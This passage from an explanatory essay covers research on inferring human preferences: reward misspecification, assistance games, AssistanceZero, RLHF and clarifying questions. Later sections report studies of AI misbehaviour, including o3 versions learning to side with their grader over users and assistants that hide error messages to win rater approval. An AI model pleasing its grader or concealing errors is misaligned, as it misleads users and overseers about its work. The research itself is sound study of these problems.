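Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in four simulated grid worlds, where a robot learned from demonstrations how much a person disliked lava and delay. They measured regret, here the reward lost compared with a robot that knew which options the person had considered. Average regret was close to zero when the best option was on both the person's list of options and the robot's. When only the robot's list contained the best option, average regret was 0.23 if that list also included everything the person had considered. If it left out some of her options,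 the average was 2.06 and the worst case was nearly 25.

They therefore suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short. They also prove that a wrong list does no harm on average if the person would choose the same thing from their own list and the robot's, and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. Designers can't count on that symmetry, because people's blind spots are systematic. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided all the lava would have been better. This seemingly very minor misunderstanding led to a regret of 0.67.

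### How accurate must the human model be?

Every human model will be somewhat wrong, so a great deal depends on whether small errors in the model cause small errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that they need not. For any data, any assumed human model and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who fits the model within that margin in every situation but whose reward function is very far from the inferred one. (The theorem requires actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel.)

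Suppose Harriet picks a point on a scale from 0 to 1. A number θ describes her taste, and a low θ means that she likes low points. She picks 1, and Robbie infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ greatly overvalue one tiny stretch of the scale, which contains 1. Robbie's model of her is wrong only about that stretch. Making the stretch narrower can make the model as accurate as one likes without improving his conclusion.

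Real people are unlikely to have a bias at exactly the points a machine happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude such cases, and proved that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They average it over the situations the person actually meets. The result requires that

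- a single value of θ fits the data best under the true account of the person, so there is no unresolvable ambiguity;
- in both the true and the assumed account, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c.

The second condition, called strong log-concavity, means that as θ rises, an action can become more popular and then less popular, but can't then become more popular again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Many simple biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found an ordinary navigation problem that doesn't. In a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

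Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be weak. For a person whose discount factor is γ* when the machine assumes γ, they show that the model's error is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

The paper's grid experiments had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the person used 0.97 instead, the formula would allow a model error of up to 500. The unknown θ lay between 1 and 4, so its squared error could not exceed 9. The bound would therefore rule out some errors only if c were above 111.

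The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In simulations of short-sighted people, people who overestimated their control, and people still learning a task, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play *Lunar Lander*, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined play, then changed the machine's human model in steps from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The more closely the model matched the players, the more accurately the machine inferred where the pad was.

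This is one of the few tests with real human errors, but it was an easy one. The machine had to infer a single number, and the experimenters knew the answer because they had placed the pad. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

### Which errors in a reward function matter?

Two reward functions can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. Joar Skalse and his co-authors, who included Russell on one paper, worked out when such differences matter. They sort reward functions into equivalence classes in two ways. Two functions belong to the same OPT class if they have the same best policies, and to the same ORD class if they rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random.

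Suppose Harriet can spend a free hour running, reading or sleeping, worth 2, 1 and 0 to her. Here are some alternatives that Robbie might infer:

| Running, reading, sleeping | Same best policy? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | yes | yes |
| 4, 1, 0 | yes | no: tossing a coin between running and sleeping now beats reading |
| 2, 0, 1 | yes | no: sleeping now beats reading |
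| 1, 2, 0 | no | no |

Any of the first three rows will do if Robbie only has to choose among all three options, but the third row will mislead him if running becomes impossible.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions are in the same ORD class exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward, as in the example of the short cut that might be better dry or muddy. The third, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 0.9, a person might receive an extra 90 on entering a state and lose 100 on leaving it a step later. She discounts the later loss to 90, so she is no better or worse off.

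Skalse and colleagues used these changes to describe what unlimited data of each kind leaves open, assuming that the machine has the right human model:

| Evidence | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|
| every best action of a perfectly rational person | anything that leaves the best policies the same |
| Boltzmann choices, with β known | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Boltzmann comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour, with β known | rewards for moves that can't happen |
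| error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

The ambiguity is harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same decision. In an unchanged environment, the first three kinds of evidence always determine the best policy, but error-free comparisons may not. They can show that Harriet prefers running to reading and reading to sleeping, but not whether she would rather read or let a coin toss decide between running and sleeping.

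As with the muddy short cut, ambiguity about the reward function that is harmless in one environment can matter in a new one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares economists' methods with IRL, cites a 2022 proof that data from several environments can prevent this. An inferred reward function will carry over to new environments, even if the data do not fully identify it, provided that the observed environments respond to actions in linearly independent ways, meaning that no environment's response is a weighted mixture of the others.

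### How much error the theory tolerates

Skalse and Abate found that assuming Boltzmann rationality works much better than assuming perfect rationality when the human model is wrong. Suppose β is 1 and running, reading and sleeping are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Harriet. She runs about 67% of the time, reads 24% and sleeps 9%. If Robbie thinks β is 2, he infers values of 1, 0.5 and 0, which rank every policy correctly. If he assumes she is perfectly rational, he has to conclude that she likes all three equally, since she sometimes chooses each of them.

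They also prove that the Boltzmann model finds the best policy for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often, whatever pattern her other choices follow. This covers a lot of careless behavior, but not Bob's smoking if he would be better off stopping, because his most common choice is then the wrong one.

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose a run causes Harriet 91 units of discomfort today and brings her 100 units of well-being tomorrow, and that staying in is worth 0. She values tomorrow at 0.90 of today, so the run is worth −91 + 90 = −1, and with β = 1 she goes 27% of the time. Robbie knows how much discomfort the run causes her but thinks her discount factor is 0.92. To explain her choices, he infers that tomorrow's benefit is only 97.8. He therefore advises her to stay in when he plans for her at 0.92, although the true benefit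 makes the run worth +1 at that rate.

The loss is small here, but it grows with the stakes. If the run cost 9,001 and brought 10,000, the same error of 0.02 would lose her 199. Even if the error were only 0.001, Robbie would still rank the two options wrongly once tomorrow's benefit exceeded 1,000. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also by Skalse and Abate, proves a general result of this kind. If nothing limits the possible reward functions, any error about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions, however small, can prevent a reasonably accurate answer.

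They measure accuracy by the distance between two reward functions, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 when both rank all policies the same way. To calculate it, they remove from each function whatever potential shaping and S′-redistribution could change, scale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. They could not rule out errors as large as 0.5, which is very large on this scale.

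Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. Suppose Harriet values running at 20, and either reading at 1 and sleeping at 0 or the reverse. With β = 1, she runs more than 99.999% of the time in both cases. The slightest error in recording her behaviour, or in the human model, could make Robbie confuse the two cases. He would discover the mistake only if she could not run, for example because of a broken ankle, and he had to choose between reading and sleeping.

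These results seem to contradict the reassuring theorem of Hong and colleagues, but the two papers use different measures and assumptions. Hong and colleagues measure the numerical gap between two sets of parameters, and their log-concavity condition excludes people whose behaviour hardly changes when their preferences do. Skalse and Abate compare rankings and allow every reward function. They object that numerically close parameters can produce opposite rankings, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds. However, Skalse and Abate's own guarantee is very demanding, because a single strange reward function can break it. They note that restricting the possible functions might avoid some of the failures, if the true one is still included.

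Such a restriction is much easier to justify for a narrow task than for complete preferences. A designer can safely assume that no choice of drink brings Harriet 10,000 units of benefit next year. Decisions about careers or climate policy often involve large sacrifices now for large benefits later, and a small mistake about how people value the future can then reverse the recommendation.

### Models trained on millions of choices

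Since 2024, psychologists have had much better predictors of human behaviour. *Centaur* (2024) introduced a language model of the same name, made by further training an existing model on Psych-101, a collection of psychological experiments written out in ordinary language. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of treating prediction as explanation, the collection covers 160 experiments and about 10 million choices by some 60,000 people. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur predicted people's choices better than both the original language model and existing cognitive models, including in tasks that were not in its training data.

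It is not clear how far this success extends. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that hidden regularities in the data may account for part of it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained smaller models on the same data and acknowledges that nobody has tested them in conditions that produce more extreme results than the experiments did. Centaur's developers say the data lack information about individual differences, which Russell's machines would need because he wants a separate model of each person.

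Even a perfect predictor would leave Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unsolved. The maze experiments of Shah and colleagues show this on a small scale, because they also measured how often each method predicted a person's next move in new mazes:

| How the machine modelled the person | Moves predicted | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| learned planner, no assumption that people are nearly optimal | 69% | 3% |
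| learned planner, near-optimality assumed | 61% | 86% |
| learned planner, some goals known | 60% | 90% |
| perfect planning, calculated exactly | 24% | 72% |

The worst predictor recovered most of the reward, while the best was almost useless for finding out what people wanted. Prediction scores are a rough guide in these mazes because several moves are often equally good. But the result in the top row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

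Better prediction did help in *Lunar Lander*, where the experimenters already knew the goal. The imitation program learned how people fall short when they are trying to reach a particular pad, which is what a planner describes. Centaur predicts what someone will do in a situation without representing their goal separately. *Not Even Wrong* observes that the method removes the need for any cognitive modeller. That is convenient for prediction, but it leaves nobody to identify which parts of the behaviour were errors.

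Large behavioural datasets could still supply part of what is missing. Psych-101 includes gambling tasks called multi-armed bandits, in which people try to find which of several options pays best. If one assumes that the participants wanted to win, their goal is known, and a machine could learn from their choices how people miscalculate, much as Shah and colleagues' network did from 7,000 demonstrations. It would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when they choose a career or a place to live, where there is no score to check the answer against.

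Those decisions also take place over years, during which people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, and studies how to infer the reward function of someone who is still improving. This replaces an unrealistic assumption with a weaker one, but the machine must still distinguish a person who has become better at getting what she wants from one who now wants something else.

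## Have assistance games worked at scale, and do language models use them?

Even with a perfect model of humans, Robbie must still decide what to do while unsure what Harriet wants. For years, researchers could calculate good decisions only in very small games. In 2025 a Berkeley team trained an assistant that helped real people build houses in a video game, although the assistant couldn't see the plans. Companies usually train language models by a different method, which lacks most of the defining features of an assistance game.

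### Why the games are hard to solve

A plan for Robbie has to cover everything Harriet might do, what he would conclude from it, and what he would do next. The number of possible plans grows very quickly. Suppose Harriet and Robbie each act once, with five actions available to each, and she has one of ten possible preferences. Her strategy assigns an action to each preference, and his assigns a reply to each of her actions. This gives 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs of strategies, or about 30 billion.

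The 2016 method, which reduces the game to a single decision-maker, has the same problem. At each step, that decision-maker chooses a whole rule for Harriet, with an action for every preference, and in the example there are almost 10 million such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. Since Harriet knows her own preferences, the method can work out her action for each preference separately, checking 50 combinations of action and preference instead of 10 million rules. It also works when she isn't perfectly rational. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues could now solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. These games were still tiny by later standards, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

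Solving the game is harder still if Harriet doesn't know her own preferences, like Russell with durian. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps a simulated person who is learning by trial and error which of several options she likes. The robot therefore needs probabilities about her probabilities. Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the usual solvers performed very badly on this problem, so he used simulations to train a neural network with memory instead. The robot helped all four kinds of imperfect learner in the test. But a robot that ignored the person's learning could be worse than no robot. If Harriet orders durian once to find out how it tastes, such a robot takes the order as a sign that she likes it.

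### Acting before the answer is known

A simpler way to build a helpful machine is to use two modules, one that learns a reward function from people and another that looks for behaviour that scores well on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that a machine can do better if a single module does both.

Shah explained the argument on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and she might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust. Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another hour, and Alice will be home in an hour:

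| What the robot does | Pie ready after Alice gets home | Chance of the right filling |
|---|---|---|
| guesses the filling and starts at once | 1 hour | 1 in 3 |
| finds out what she wants, then starts | 2 hours | certain |
| makes the crust, asks her, then adds the filling | 1 hour | certain |

The last plan includes a question that the robot can't ask yet. A planner that receives a finished reward function cannot make this plan, because it can't ask questions. Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game in two phases, with all the communication in the first phase and all the other actions in the second.

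An assistive robot can also limit itself to questions whose answers would affect its plans. If there are no cherries in the house, it doesn't need to ask how much Alice likes them. A separate learning module might ask anyway, because the answer would improve its estimate of her preferences.

Letting the two modules take turns would remove some of the difference, but the planner would still not account for what it was about to learn. Suppose apple is slightly more likely than either of the other two fillings, and tastes best in a special crust that would ruin them. The planner would make the special crust, whereas an assistive robot might make a plain one that suits all three.

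### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, computed plans of this kind in *AssistanceZero* (2025) for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint of a house, but both the human and the assistant can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Both players gain 1 point for each correct action and lose 1 for each incorrect action. The houses came from an earlier study in which people had built whatever they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

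Each position can hold one of ten types of block, counting air, so 400 positions are enough to give 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Most of these arrangements look nothing like a house, and an assistant that has seen many houses can rule them out.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when good rewards follow them. PPO easily learned to build houses whose blueprint it could see, but it was useless when the blueprint was hidden. If three types of block are equally likely in some position, placing one of them earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 of a point on average, so the assistant has to be more than 50% sure before it gains anything. Early in training it was almost never that sure, so it learned that placing blocks is usually a mistake and mostly stopped placing them. The reward was also very noisy because it depended on the human's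 actions too.

Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant would have a reason to stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them instead.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth, and in the building game both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that estimates

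- which type of block belongs in each position of the finished house;
- what the human will do next;
- which of the assistant's own actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come.

The assistant plans ahead by simulating one of its actions, drawing a likely human action from its predictions, and averaging the reward over the houses it considers possible. It then updates its prediction of the house based on what the simulated human did, and repeats the process. Its plans therefore account for what it expects to learn, as the pie robot's do. After each batch of games, the researchers train the network to predict the real blueprint, the human's real actions and the rewards that followed, and to imitate the search's choices.

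In tests with a simulated human and unfamiliar houses, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

A version of the network that couldn't remember earlier moves made no useful contribution. But the assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so by then the network had learned to choose good actions without looking ahead.

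### Which simulated human to practise with

An assistant that has practised only with a simulated human may be no use to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping, and compared several human models with the recordings:

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
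|---|---|---|---|
| seeks reward, trained with PPO | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| seeks reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| imitates people | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| imitates people and plans ahead | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO model, which approximates the field's usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions least accurately. Assistants trained with either of the reward-seeking models were also the least helpful to the other simulated humans. The purely imitative model predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The best assistants were trained with the model that plans ahead while favouring moves a person would probably make.

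This supports Russell's view that machines need a realistic account of how people act. The researchers could build one easily because they had given each participant the blueprint and so knew their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise when the experimenter chooses the goal, because any block that departs from the blueprint is a mistake by definition. In Shah and colleagues' maze experiments, the best learned planner also depended on knowing some of the goals in advance.

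### The study with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two others trained roughly as companies train language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed, and acted when it was confident, much as an autocomplete program does. They made the second by training the first further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. With the best simulated human, which needed 245 actions to build alone, these two assistants saved 4 or 5 actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65.

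In a study, sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. Nobody told them which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human player's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones itself.

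The comparison behind these ratings favoured AssistanceZero, which could practise in simulation, while the imitating assistant learned how to help from only nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main way of training assistants to please people, because they thought a rater could hardly judge a single action such as moving left rather than up. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can plan well across an enormous number of possible goals, but not that assistance games produce better assistants than human feedback does.

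The assistant's uncertainty was also fairly easy to handle. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right. The score is a sum over blocks, so the expected value of placing a block depends only on the probability that this block is correct. Suppose two walls are either both brick or both wood. The network can give each wall a 50% chance of being brick without representing that they match, as long as it revises both predictions when the human starts building one of them. Complete preferences are seldom a sum of separate parts like this. Harriet may want a job in Paris only if her partner can find one there too. The participants also didn't have to work out what kind of house to want, and none of them cared about anything the scoring left out.

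Shah once said he did not work on such algorithms because there were no good methods for handling probabilities over complicated reward functions. AssistanceZero addresses this well for building plans, where the computer can check every prediction against the blueprint, but there is no comparable record of a person's complete preferences to train a network on.

### A guarantee, and its conditions

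AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good strategy. In 2026 several Berkeley researchers, again including Russell, proved such a guarantee for a simpler setting in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues). In this setting, a human and an assistant play the same short game T times. In each round the human has one of a finite number of preferences and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see their shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

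Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e of this, or about 63%, minus an allowance for learning that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The allowance therefore matters less as the game continues. If the two players share a codebook at the start, it shrinks to roughly √T. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in general, assuming RP ≠ NP, a close relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

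The players have to develop a common code without discussing it. The human's algorithm works out what a central planner would have told both players to do. It is designed to change strategy rarely, so that the assistant has time to learn the best response. The assistant's algorithm is designed to adapt quickly when the human's strategy does change.

Several conditions separate this from the theorem Russell hoped for:

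- The human has to follow an algorithm too, and a fairly complicated one.
- The assistant sees the reward after every round. It never has to infer from behaviour alone whether it did well, so the problem is one of coordination.
- Her preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed in advance. The assistant cannot influence what she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what anyone can learn if later preferences may depend on earlier play.

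The guarantee may also be uninformative for a very long time. The allowance depends on the number of actions. If each player has ten actions and the formula's unspecified constant is taken as 1, the allowance exceeds the total reward available for more than 100 trillion rounds. Bounds like this are usually very pessimistic, and the algorithms may learn much faster in practice.

### How language models learn what people want

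Developers of language models used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead of assistance games. People compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Chan writes that this had become the default by 2022, in "a much cruder form" than the assistance game. No human acts alongside the machine during training, and nothing represents people's uncertainty about their own preferences. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and that the theory was not very fruitful.

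RLHF usually produces one reward model for all users. If half the raters like brief answers and half like detailed ones, the reward model may score both styles about the same, so the language model earns no extra reward for finding out which style Harriet likes. The assistant in an assistance game would keep a probability for each style and revise it as she talks. Laidlaw and colleagues add that raters usually judge a single reply, so a clarifying question may look worse to them than a confident answer, even if it would lead to a better conversation.

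Shah doesn't think assistance games and RLHF are alternatives, because an assistance game describes how a machine should behave once people are using it, while RLHF is a way of training it. Developers could use human feedback to train a machine that behaves like a player in an assistance game. He has described today's chatbots as very much like assistants, which he counts as a successful prediction, though he doubts the Berkeley research had much to do with it.

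His main reservation is about what training can guarantee. He sees training a neural network as finding a program that performs well on the training data, and many different programs would. Some might keep track of what Harriet could want and update as they learn more, while others might follow rules that give the same answers on the training data and different ones elsewhere. Developers select for behaviour and can't directly choose the reasoning behind it. This also applies to AssistanceZero. Its designers gave the network a separate part for predicting the blueprint, but the part that chooses actions worked equally well without the search, and nobody wrote the rules it follows.

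A program that tries to please whoever grades it would do well in training. As long as the grader and the user want the same thing, it would be indistinguishable from a program that tries to help the user. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can favour grader-pleasing, but it comes from a single run and from beliefs the researchers planted.

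Pleasing the rater does the most harm when the rater can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines human feedback in this situation. Suppose an assistant installs software correctly 80% of the time, and the rater sees only whether an error message appears. An assistant that reports its errors gets approval 80% of the time. An equally reliable assistant that suppresses the messages gets approval every time, so training favours it. Hidden information also weakened the case for deference in the off-switch game, although both players in that game shared a goal.

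Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes this incentive, because the assistant's score depends on whether it really helped, not on whether the human thinks it did. This was true in their building game, where the computer compared the result with the blueprint. For language models, they suggest collecting a large set of written tasks, having one model play a user with a task in mind, and having another judge at the end whether the assistant completed it. For coding tasks, hidden tests could do the judging. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user, but it would still be learning to satisfy a judge that could check only what the task description or the tests contain. If later versions of o3 learned to side with their grader, an assistant trained this way might do the same.

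### Asking before acting

Other researchers build the assistance game around an unmodified language model, as Ma and colleagues do in their system for open-ended goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes another such system, REVOIR, which decides whether to ask a question or proceed with the task.

Suppose Robbie is writing Harriet a cake recipe. She is equally likely to want it with or without dairy, and the recipe is worth 10 to her if he gets this right and 0 if not. Her favourite icing colour is equally likely to be any of eight, and getting it right adds 0.5. Each question she answers subtracts 1.

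| Question | Information in the answer | Benefit of asking, before the cost |
|---|---|---|
| With or without dairy? | 1 bit | 5 |
| Which colour of icing? | 3 bits | 0.44 |

A machine that tries to reduce its uncertainty as fast as possible asks about the icing colour. Under the argument from the pie robot, it should instead guess the colour and ask about dairy, because a question is worth asking only when the value of the answer exceeds the burden of asking. Leaving the icing aside, asking about dairy is worth 10, minus 1 for the question, or 9. If correcting a finished recipe also subtracted 1, guessing would be better, at 9.5, because Harriet would have to correct the recipe only half the time.

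REVOIR makes such comparisons in ordinary language. A language model generates several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to some possible questions, updates its scores after each answer, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

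In a simulated kitchen where each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In another test, on 2,000 ambiguous queries, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more.

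Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above its low setting, it requested very few clarifications, and other models showed a similar pattern. The researchers think such models spend the extra effort composing a better answer instead of checking whether they understood the question. They tested fairly small models, so this may not be true of the strongest ones. Language models also played all the users. People who checked 89 decisions by the simulated user to accept an answer agreed with 72 of them, but REVOIR has not yet been tested with real users.

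These systems partly answer Shah's objection, because the designers write the belief down explicitly instead of relying on training to produce one. But the possible intentions, their scores and the simulated answers still come from a language model. The belief can also be short-lived. Ma and colleagues' system clears its list of goals and starts again if a conversation gets too long for the underlying language model.

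### Helping without inferring goals

A machine might avoid having to infer people's preferences by giving them more control over what happens to them. Researchers measure this control by empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information a person's actions can carry about the resulting situation. If each of Harriet's actions reliably leads to a different situation, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations she can reach. When she can enter two rooms, it is 1 bit. If a robot unlocks six more, it rises to 3 bits, and the robot doesn't need to know which room she wants.

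In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues trained assistants with a reward of this kind. They added an estimate of the person's empowerment to a general reward for things like avoiding collisions, with a coefficient to balance the two. Empowerment can be calculated exactly only in simple environments, so they used an approximation. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues object that earlier methods looked only one step ahead, and they extend the idea to a person's influence over many steps. They avoid inferring rewards because a slightly wrong reward function can make an assistant do serious harm. Shallow Review's list of current research, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, includes a later paper by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which applies the approach to language models.

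Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't apply to such an assistant, because the assistant never tries to infer a reward function. But it still relies on a normative assumption, that more control is good for people. This is sensible when the robot is opening doors, and it might well be safer than a bad guess about what someone wants, but it is less sensible when people want to limit their own options. If Bob asked an empowering assistant to throw out his cigarettes and make sure he couldn't buy more, the assistant would have a reason to refuse, because complying would leave him with fewer options.

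## Are complete preferences the right thing to infer?

In an assistance game, Harriet has complete and fixed preferences, represented by θ, before Robbie begins to look for them. So far the difficulty has mostly been finding θ. Another objection is that nothing like θ may exist. People may have no settled view about most possible futures, may change their minds about others, and may hold values they can't weigh against each other. Russell discusses much of this in *Human Compatible* and concedes a good deal.

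He is least worried about people not knowing their own preferences. His durian example already allowed for this. Similarly, he can't say which of two Go positions he prefers, because he can't work out where each one leads. Harriet may also be wrong about what she wants. She might avoid durian for years, sure that she hates it, and then love it when someone slips a piece into her fruit salad. Robbie can therefore treat her opinion as fallible evidence of what she would like, and could even suggest that she try some durian.

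### Which self should choose?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a former colleague of Russell's at Berkeley, raised a harder problem by arguing that each person has two selves with conflicting preferences. The experiencing self lives through each moment, while the remembering self looks back and decides what to do next.

The simplest evidence comes from an experiment with cold water. In one trial, each subject held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, the subject did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied, and there was a seven-minute break between them. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most subjects chose the longer one.

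Kahneman explains this by saying that people remember an experience mostly by its worst and last moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose the discomfort is 1 unit per second at 14°C and 0.8 at 15°C. The short trial then adds up to 60 units and the long one to 84, so the experiencing self should prefer the short one. But the average of the worst and last moments is 1 for the short trial and 0.9 for the long one, so the remembering self prefers the long one.

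This result is awkward for Russell's definition of preferences, in which Harriet experiences two possible lives as films and then chooses between them. Kahneman's subjects did almost the same on a small scale, going through both experiences in full before choosing, and their choice may still have been a mistake. If people judge whole lives in the same way, the film test would favour a life with a good ending over one with more good years.

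Kahneman was undecided. He wrote that the remembering self had made a mistake, but also that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want. Russell leans towards what people want. He thinks that if Harriet has tried Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because her pleasure, added up second by second, was higher with Coke. He also points out that memories have value of their own, since one wonderful day can sustain a person through years of drudgery.

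Russell's position affects the mathematics of assistance games, which add up the rewards from each step. He says researchers originally adopted such sums for convenience. Harriet might prefer five days worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five days worth 10 each, although the totals are 40 and 50. A machine can represent this preference if its reward function applies to the whole sequence of days. But it then has far more possible functions to consider, and each week of Harriet's life gives it one observation instead of seven.

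### When preferences change

Russell distinguishes between updating a preference and changing it. Harriet updates her preferences when she learns more about tastes she already had. Her preferences change when something alters the tastes themselves, as a drug or brain surgery might. If she dislikes her first olive and loves her twentieth, Robbie may be unable to tell whether she uncovered an existing taste for olives or acquired a new one.

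The difference matters because a change raises the question of which preferences Robbie should serve. People's wishes about medical treatment at the end of life often change dramatically once they are seriously ill, and it isn't obvious whether doctors should follow the earlier wishes or the later ones. Russell also gives the example of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore whatever he said while he was listening. In his case the earlier preferences seem right to follow.

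As a general rule, Russell thinks machines should satisfy the current preferences of the people alive at the time. If people in 2099, after careful thought, want to override preferences that people in 2019 built into their machines, he thinks they should be able to. Refusing them would be like writing a constitution that nobody can amend. This rule is sensible for slow changes between generations, but it creates a problem when the machine itself can change what people want.

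### What a machine can gain by changing people

In the original game, Robbie gains nothing by altering Harriet's preferences, because his payoff depends on the θ she started with. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, studied what happens when θ can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the machine does.

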